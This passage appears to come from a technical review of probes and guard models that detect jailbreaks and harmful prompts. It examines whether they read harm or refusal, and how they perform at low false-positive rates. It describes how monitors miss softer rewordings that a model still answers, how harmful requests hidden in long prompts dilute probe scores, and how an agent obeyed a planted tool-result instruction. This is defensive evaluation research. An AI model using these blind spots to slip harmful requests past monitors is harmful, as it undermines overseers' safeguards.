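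Plain harmful requests show the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the wrapper doesn't create it, although that figure rests on only five successes. A simple explanation is that Llama refuses the requests it represents as most harmful, and these also get the highest scores. A refusal detector would rank attacks in the same order, so the reversal doesn't show whether the score measures harmfulness or refusal.

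Some of the reversal comes from differences between wrappers. Three of the five produced only two successes each, and comparing scores relative to each wrapper's average raised the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333, still below chance. With a second judge, which found only 14 successes, the unadjusted AUROC was again 0.220. The reversal didn't appear for Mistral-7B, where the AUROC was 0.491, but that model already gave harmful answers to 68% of the plain requests.

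Hidden states seem to give a similar result. Luo and colleagues adapted a method that estimates, at each layer, how strongly the model favours refusal words over agreement words. The adapted method separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.782, but ranked successful attacks with an AUROC of 0.248.

Detectors that use other internal signals can detect successful attacks better than unsuccessful ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares prompt injection detectors on both kinds of attack. On a Qwen model, a detector called PIShield had an AUROC of 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for unsuccessful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention goes to the untrusted text, scored 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.690 for unsuccessful ones.

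### Training probes to predict success

A developer who wants to catch successful jailbreaks could train a probe to predict success directly. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the hidden state of the last token to predict whether each attempt would succeed, using equal numbers of successes and failures.

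In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Kirch, Field and Casper tested one model, Gemma-7B. On jailbreak methods seen in training, a linear probe was 93% accurate and a small neural network 87%. When they left one method out of training and tested on it, average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the network, and accuracy on some methods was below the 50% expected from guessing. The 2025 version covers five models. Accuracy on methods seen in training exceeded 80% for three of them and was at least 70% for the other two. Average accuracy on held-out methods was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Ministral-8B, the easiest model to jailbreak, transferred consistently better than the others.

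Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, but the probes may instead be partly detecting which method was used. In the first version, hidden states clustered by method, and the methods' success rates had a median of 4% and a maximum of 83%. If one method succeeded in 800 of 1,000 attempts and another in 50 of 1,000, and failures were dropped at random until they equalled the 850 successes, a classifier using only the method would be about 88% accurate. That information wouldn't help on a single held-out method with equal numbers of successes and failures. As in leave-one-dataset-out testing, the drop in accuracy on held-out methods could come from losing this shortcut, from real differences between methods, or from both.

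Luo and colleagues later tested whether a classifier learns more than which wrapper is present. They trained it to predict whether their own wrapped prompts would succeed, using the same attention measurements as before, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930. A baseline that used each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower, so the classifier had learned more than the wrapper's identity. Its AUROC was still 0.875 on wrappers left out of training. This is an easier test than transfer between Kirch and colleagues' methods, because all five wrappers are fixed templates around the same requests. On WildJailbreak's more varied prompts, the classifier scored 0.725, not far above the 0.651 of a TF-IDF classifier. With the second judge's labels, Luo and colleagues could no longer tell whether the classifier had learned more than the wrappers' success rates.

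### When refusal follows the wrapper

Wrapped harmless prompts also matter when testing detectors that read refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measured refusals of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. It tested the requests plain, encoded by character substitution inside a template that labels the text as encoded, and unencoded inside the same template.

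| Refusal rate | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93% | 10% | 93% | 11% |
| Template only | 99% | 83% | 92% | 12% |
| Template and encoding | 98% | 99% | 88% | 33% |

The usual test, which contains only harmful requests, makes the two models look similar. Adding harmless requests shows that Llama refuses nearly everything in this format, mostly because of the template, while Qwen still distinguishes many harmless requests from harmful ones. A probe that perfectly predicted refusal would therefore mostly detect the wrapper on Llama but still separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well on Qwen. The results also depend on the encoding. With a different character substitution, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

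Of 11 papers on attacks that transform the input, only one reported, as a control, how often models refused transformed harmless content or how often a judge flagged it.

The same paper withdrew a probe result because of a problem that can affect any paired test. The researchers fitted a harm direction to plain prompts, and it separated the encoded versions almost perfectly in all four models. But the training data included the plain version of every encoded prompt, so the direction could have succeeded by recognising individual requests. When the researchers held requests out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below each model's score on unseen plain prompts. With training sets of equal size, including the plain versions raised AUROC by 0.19 to 0.38. All versions of a request therefore need to be on the same side of the train-test split, as they were when Luo and colleagues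 trained their success classifier.

### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate the request from its wrapper within the hidden state. They call the two parts the goal and the framing. They used GPT-4.1 to combine harmful and harmless goals with various framings, producing a dataset of 6,269 prompts, including plain ones. They then trained a network to turn each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal vectors whatever their framing, and prompts with the same framing should have similar framing vectors whatever their goal.

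They measured the separation with $\eta^2$, the share of a vector's variance that is associated with each factor.

| | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vector: goal | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Goal vector: framing | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Framing vector: framing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Framing vector: goal | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

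The separation between goal and framing is only partial. In Llama, the framing vector is associated almost as strongly with the goal as with the framing. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, because they expect some of the overlap to help detection.

FrameShield is explicitly designed to detect the wrapper. It learns the normal range of framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags prompts whose vectors fall far outside that range. The version that also chooses the best layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector.

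That accuracy is puzzling, because Farzam and colleagues created harmless prompts by having GPT-4.1 replace the goal of a harmful prompt with a harmless one. If the framing stayed the same, a detector that used only the framing couldn't distinguish the two prompts. Either the framing vector carries enough information about the goal to separate them, or GPT-4.1 also changed the framing.

The rewriting may also have changed which prompts are harmful. Farzam and colleagues label one example harmless that began as a question about how cults have indoctrinated people. Its wrapped version asks for a novel chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies and manipulation techniques. A detector that flagged this version might be responding to the framing or to a more harmful request. Rechecking the labels after the rewriting, then reporting how often FrameShield flags each combination of goal and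 framing, would help distinguish these explanations.

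## Tests under deployment conditions

Many of the test sets described so far contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Very few of the prompts a deployed detector receives are harmful, so most of its alarms can be false even if it seldom flags a harmless one.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are true. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts is harmful, the recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

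$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Raising recall to 100% would increase this share only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

Because harmful requests are rare in deployment, a confound that hardly affects AUROC can cause nearly all of a detector's alarms. This can happen, for example, if a technical term makes the detector flag 1% of ordinary traffic.

### Why AUROC is a poor guide to alarms

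A detector can have an AUROC of 0.98 and catch no harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. This happens if 2% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 98% score below every harmful prompt.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result with a planted instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

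This test is strict because each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If each of ten safe attempts had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, about 40% of such cases would have at least one. The same happens in a chatbot when a detector checks every message but the developer counts false alarms per conversation. Gao labels this result as having too little support because the test had fewer than the 40 positive cases required in advance.

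Two other experiments used monitors that combine hidden states with visible text. The monitor for inputs where a mistake would have serious consequences had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of cases at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor for predicting refusals had a lower AUROC of 0.935 but detected 72%. The tasks differ, but Gao also found that in one comparison within the refusal data, AUROC fell while results at the 10% threshold improved.

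Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new data. In the agent experiment, thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than $\alpha$, a developer who sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

That is 59 examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. All of them have to come from the kind of traffic the detector will monitor in use.

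These experiments measure overall performance. None of them tests whether a harmfulness probe reads harm or refusal.

### The model's own refusals as a baseline

A monitor with high recall at a low false-positive rate can still be of little use if the model would have refused the same prompts anyway. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's refusals as a detector, counting each refused prompt as flagged. This detector needs nothing beyond the model itself, so a monitor should catch more harmful prompts than refusals do at the same false-positive rate.

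The tests covered 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote up to 256 tokens in reply to each prompt, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from Latent Guard's list. The test set combines the rewritten prompts described earlier. Its 1,712 harmful prompts have new wording, a respectable-sounding justification or a jailbreak wrapper, and its 536 harmless prompts have alarming words or a wrapper.

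The median refusal rates were 4.5% on the harmless prompts and 32% on the harmful ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. If a model refused 24 harmless prompts, they set the threshold just below the 24th-highest harmless score. They then counted how many harmful prompts scored above it.

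They did this for 38 monitors, which differ in method, training data and the token they read. The table gives some of the results, along with those for text classifiers and a guard model. The last column counts only statistically reliable differences.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) | Models where it beat refusal / did worse |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard, end of user's text | 22.5% | 0 / 13 |
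| Linear probe, end of user's text | 31.5% | 1 / 1 |
| Latent Guard, last marker before reply | 43.9% | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, last marker before reply | 30.1% | 1 / 7 |
| TF-IDF | 23.9% | 1 / 11 |
| Neural network on text embeddings | 34.9% | 1 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 / 2 |

Latent Guard used 100 examples per class here, while the probes and text classifiers used 2,000.

Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful if its score mostly follows a judgment of the request instead of the model's plan to refuse. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate. They measured faithfulness with their cross-model statistic $\Pi$, which is near zero if a monitor's score doesn't follow its own model's refusals. Monitors with $\Pi$ of at most 0.18 gained no more than 3 percentage points over refusal. Monitors that followed refusals more closely, with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25, gained 4 to 10 points.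 No monitor had a $\Pi$ between 0.18 and 0.25.

A monitor can follow refusal and still beat it because its score is graded. A prompt that the model came close to refusing can score above the threshold even though the model answered. If the model refuses a share $\hat\pi$ of harmful prompts, and the monitor catches a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the rest, its gain over refusal is

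$$\Delta = -\hat\pi(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}.$$

For Latent Guard at the last marker, the median share of harmful prompts refused by the model was 0.32, and the median $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ were 0.94 and 0.18. With these values, the monitor loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, by missing some refused prompts and gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12, by catching some answered ones. The net gain would be about 10 points, but the actual median gain was 7.4 because medians of separate quantities don't combine exactly. A monitor that flagged only the prompts the model refuses, and all of them, would have $h_{\text{ref}} = 1$ and $h_{\text{ans}} = 0$. It would gain nothing and miss every harmful prompt that the model answers, yet it could have an excellent AUROC on an ordinary benchmark.

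Even the 12-point gain overstates Latent Guard's benefit, because some of it comes from recognising refusals that phrase matching missed. An external language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that phrase matching had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals whose wording was not on the phrase list.

Training on more harm labels made the probes at the last marker token worse. The linear probe beat the refusal baseline by 8.2 points with 100 training examples per class, but fell 2.5 points below it with 2,000. If the useful signal at that token were a judgment of harm, more labels should have improved the probe. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is the plan to refuse, and that the extra labels draw the probe away from it.

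Their title says that faithful monitors "work no better than the model's own behaviour", but this applies to using a monitor in place of refusal, and a developer would use both. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts, and a monitor flags 20 of those and 12 others. Each catches 32, but together they catch 44. They would also cause more false alarms together, so a fair test would measure how many harmful prompts the pair catches at a fixed number of false alarms. The matched comparison doesn't measure this.

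The result also depends on the mix of harmful prompts. Refusal caught only 4.7% of prompts with persuasive justifications, while most monitors caught more, up to 26% at the last token of the user's text. Refusal caught 65% of prompts that were only reworded, while most monitors at that token caught 30% to 62%. A test set with more justifications would have favoured the monitors.

The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds that flagged about 1% of plain harmless prompts, matching the model's refusal rate. The linear probe then flagged 72% of the justified requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. These rates are weaker evidence for the probe than they appear, because it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models refused 4.5% of them.

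This study controls for refusal, except where its labels are wrong. It also partly controls for wording, because its harmful and harmless prompts share jailbreak wrappers. Its thresholds are imprecise because the median threshold is based on only about 24 harmless prompts.

### Recall on the requests a model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses better labels and measures recall separately on refused and answered requests. The target model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote eight replies to each prompt. Judge models labelled the replies, and two people confirmed that the labels were accurate. A request counted as answered if at least one reply complied.

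Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping its aim the same. Gemma answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect. Each monitor's threshold let it flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table covers the indirect versions. Gemma refused 344 of the requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer wording, and the last column shows how many of these got past the monitor in a softer wording that Gemma answered.

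| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The two probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on these requests, but they miss almost four in five of the ones Gemma answers.

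The opening example looks worse with these figures. Suppose the model would answer half of the 100 harmful prompts. The linear probe would flag about 34 of the 50 that the model refuses, 11 of the 50 that it answers, and 999 harmless prompts, so about 1% of the alarms would prevent a harmful answer.

Llama Guard 3 has no access to Gemma's hidden states, yet it has the largest relative gap between refused and answered requests. It caught refused requests about six times as often as answered ones, compared with about three times for the probes. The probes' gap therefore doesn't by itself show that they detect refusal. Karne's explanation is that explicit wording makes both refusals and alarms more likely. The linear probe flagged 94% of bluntly worded requests, 79% of direct ones and 43% of indirect ones, although the requests had the same aim. Karne also steered Qwen3Guard by adding the average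 difference between its hidden states for blunt and indirect versions. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that it flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text.

An indirect request could be less harmful than the original, and a lower monitor score would then be correct. To check this, Karne had two automatic graders judge Gemma's replies as answers to the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders found at least one harmful reply. Most of the missed requests therefore led to harmful answers, though a monitor that reads only the request may have less evidence to use when the aim is implied.

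Refusal may still have influenced the probes' results in the comparison with guard models. The probes caught more of the refused requests than any guard did, but fewer of the answered ones than three of the four guards. We would expect this pattern if the probes partly read Gemma's readiness to refuse. But the probes and guards also had different training data, so we can't determine the reason from the table.

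When two monitors shared a 1% false-positive rate and either could raise the alarm, no pair did better than the best single monitor. Training on the different wordings helped far more. Qwen3Guard's recall on held-out requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98% after fine-tuning on all three versions of each harmful request, but only to 42% after fine-tuning on the same data without the rewrites. The model trained on all three versions also flagged more harmless text. Karne reduced this by adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data, which left recall at 89%.

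Karne's test controls for both refusal and wording, but it measures the false-positive rate on ordinary conversations. Mishra and colleagues found that false-positive rates can be much higher on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Asking the model directly

A developer could also ask the model whether a prompt is harmful. The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered at least 96.5% of such questions correctly, even though probes on the same models missed most HarmBench prompts when they hadn't been trained on that dataset. So the probes failed for some reason other than the models being unable to recognise the requests as harmful.

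The hidden states may have contained the judgment, but the probes learned to detect something else because their training data was narrow. Alternatively, the hidden states may represent the judgment clearly only after the model is asked for it, because the question changes how the model processes the prompt. Training probes on the same data at the end of the original prompt and at the end of the question would help distinguish these explanations.

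The 96.5% isn't good enough for deployment on its own. If all the errors were false positives and one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. Most of the prompts were also plain. Kramár and colleagues used a harder test, instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose hidden states their probes read, to classify prompts for cyber misuse. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 91% of short attack requests, but also flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks.

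The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments also caught 91%. It flagged more ordinary prompts (0.7%) but fewer of the cybersecurity questions (6.7%), at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. With varied training data, a probe can match the model's own classification on short prompts.

### Long prompts and conversations in the Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and on multi-turn conversations. The hardest change from this training data was to long prompts. The harmful long prompts contained a request hidden among whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares several detectors on different kinds of harmless and harmful prompts, with each threshold chosen on separate validation data.

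| Detector | Ordinary harmless flagged | Harmless lookalikes flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks caught | Long attacks caught | Multi-turn attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 0.9% | 36.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 12.1% | 64.1% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% |
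| Attention probe, highest token scores | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 91.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 86.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages token scores, so the harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and the other 990 tokens of the prompt score −1. The average is −0.94, well on the harmless side of zero. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it detected only 12% of the long attacks.

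Using the highest token scores instead avoids dilution, but a long prompt contains many harmless tokens, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. Such a probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, but a short harmful passage can still raise the score.

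Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither change solved the problem of conversations that turn harmful over several messages, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks. The columns don't show recall at equal false-positive rates, so small differences between rows may come from the thresholds.

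If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, about 12% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct. A second detector can make the false alarms less of a problem. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's output for the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

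The harmless lookalikes, which cybersecurity experts selected and labelled, partly control for topic and vocabulary, because a probe that flagged every mention of an exploit would wrongly flag most of them. One is a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. The results don't separate the attacks that Gemini refuses from those it answers, so a probe that only detected refusal could also do well if Gemini refuses the attacks and answers the lookalikes.

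### Technical words in harmless expert conversations

Anthropic has measured false alarms on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested guard models that protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests related to chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38%, or 19 conversations if the figure is in percentage points. Such a test shows how much a detector increases refusals for ordinary users, but not what triggers the false alarms or whether the detector relies on wording.

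*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the system, which added linear probes to the guard models. The probes score a conversation as it unfolds by averaging their token scores over the latest 16 tokens. Their training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of text.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which shares two authors with that work, reports that such probes still flagged harmless text containing technical terms, even though their training data included many harmless conversations from the same fields. One false alarm came from a novelist asking whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease, and others came from ordinary laboratory discussions. The researchers attribute these errors to the emphasis on the highest-scoring stretches of text, which allows one alarming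 term to determine the result.

The remedy has two parts. During training, a conversation's score is the average of the scores of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one high window should no longer be enough to give the whole conversation a high score. A penalty also discourages uneven scores in harmless conversations, where a spike is usually a false alarm.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new probe's recall was 35.55% higher than the earlier probe's. The paper doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but another gain in the same comparison, 16.80%, matches the difference in points between two reported scores (82.15 and 65.35). If the recall figure is also in points, the earlier probe caught at most about 64% of harmful conversations at that rate. Despite the large gain in recall, AUROC rose by less than one point, from 97.4% to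 98.2%.

It's less clear that the new probe requires evidence from separate parts of a conversation. A 16-token window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 tokens, and a single token appears in up to 16 windows. If one token scores 47 and the tokens around it score −1, every window that contains it averages 2. One token could therefore produce all eight of the highest window scores. The penalty may discourage this during training, but choosing windows that don't overlap would test the explanation more directly.

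The paper's tests on different harmless texts give better evidence about vocabulary. They use a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores about 2%. The table shows how well the new probe on Llama-3.1-8B separates the same harmful chemistry conversations from different harmless sets.

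| Harmless texts | Low-false-positive AUROC |
|---|---|
| University and school science questions (MMLU) | 99.9% |
| Random WildChat messages | 87.6% |
| Harder science questions (GPQA) | 81.2% |
| WildChat messages about chemistry | 68.0% |

The probe's score drops by almost 20 points when messages about chemistry replace the random messages, although the harmful conversations stay the same. The probe therefore responds partly to the topic or its vocabulary. The near-perfect result on MMLU shows that chemistry terms alone don't always trigger it, so the form of a text probably matters too.

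Biology is a clearer example. The researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using the rolling-window design of Kramár and colleagues. It scored 93.4% when the harmless examples were ordinary WildChat messages, but only 19.6% on an in-house set of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. The new probe scored 96.0% and 68.3% on the same two tests. Testing only on ordinary traffic would have made the two designs look almost equally good.

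The researchers also built 448 plainly harmless prompts from 64 terms associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. This set directly controls for trigger words. Every probe did worse on it, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so the problem isn't confined to probes. The new probe's AUROC was 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than the earlier design's on two models.

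On the biology tests overall, the new probe and the fine-tuned classifier scored almost the same on Llama-3.1-8B, at 82.2% and 82.4%. On a broader collection of high-stakes conversations, the classifier scored 74.0% and the probe 66.5%. None of these comparisons separates conversations in which the model refused from those in which it helped, so they test whether a detector relies on wording but not whether it relies on refusal. The remaining errors included false alarms on requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Technical vocabulary runs throughout these conversations, so requiring more of it can't prevent the false alarms.
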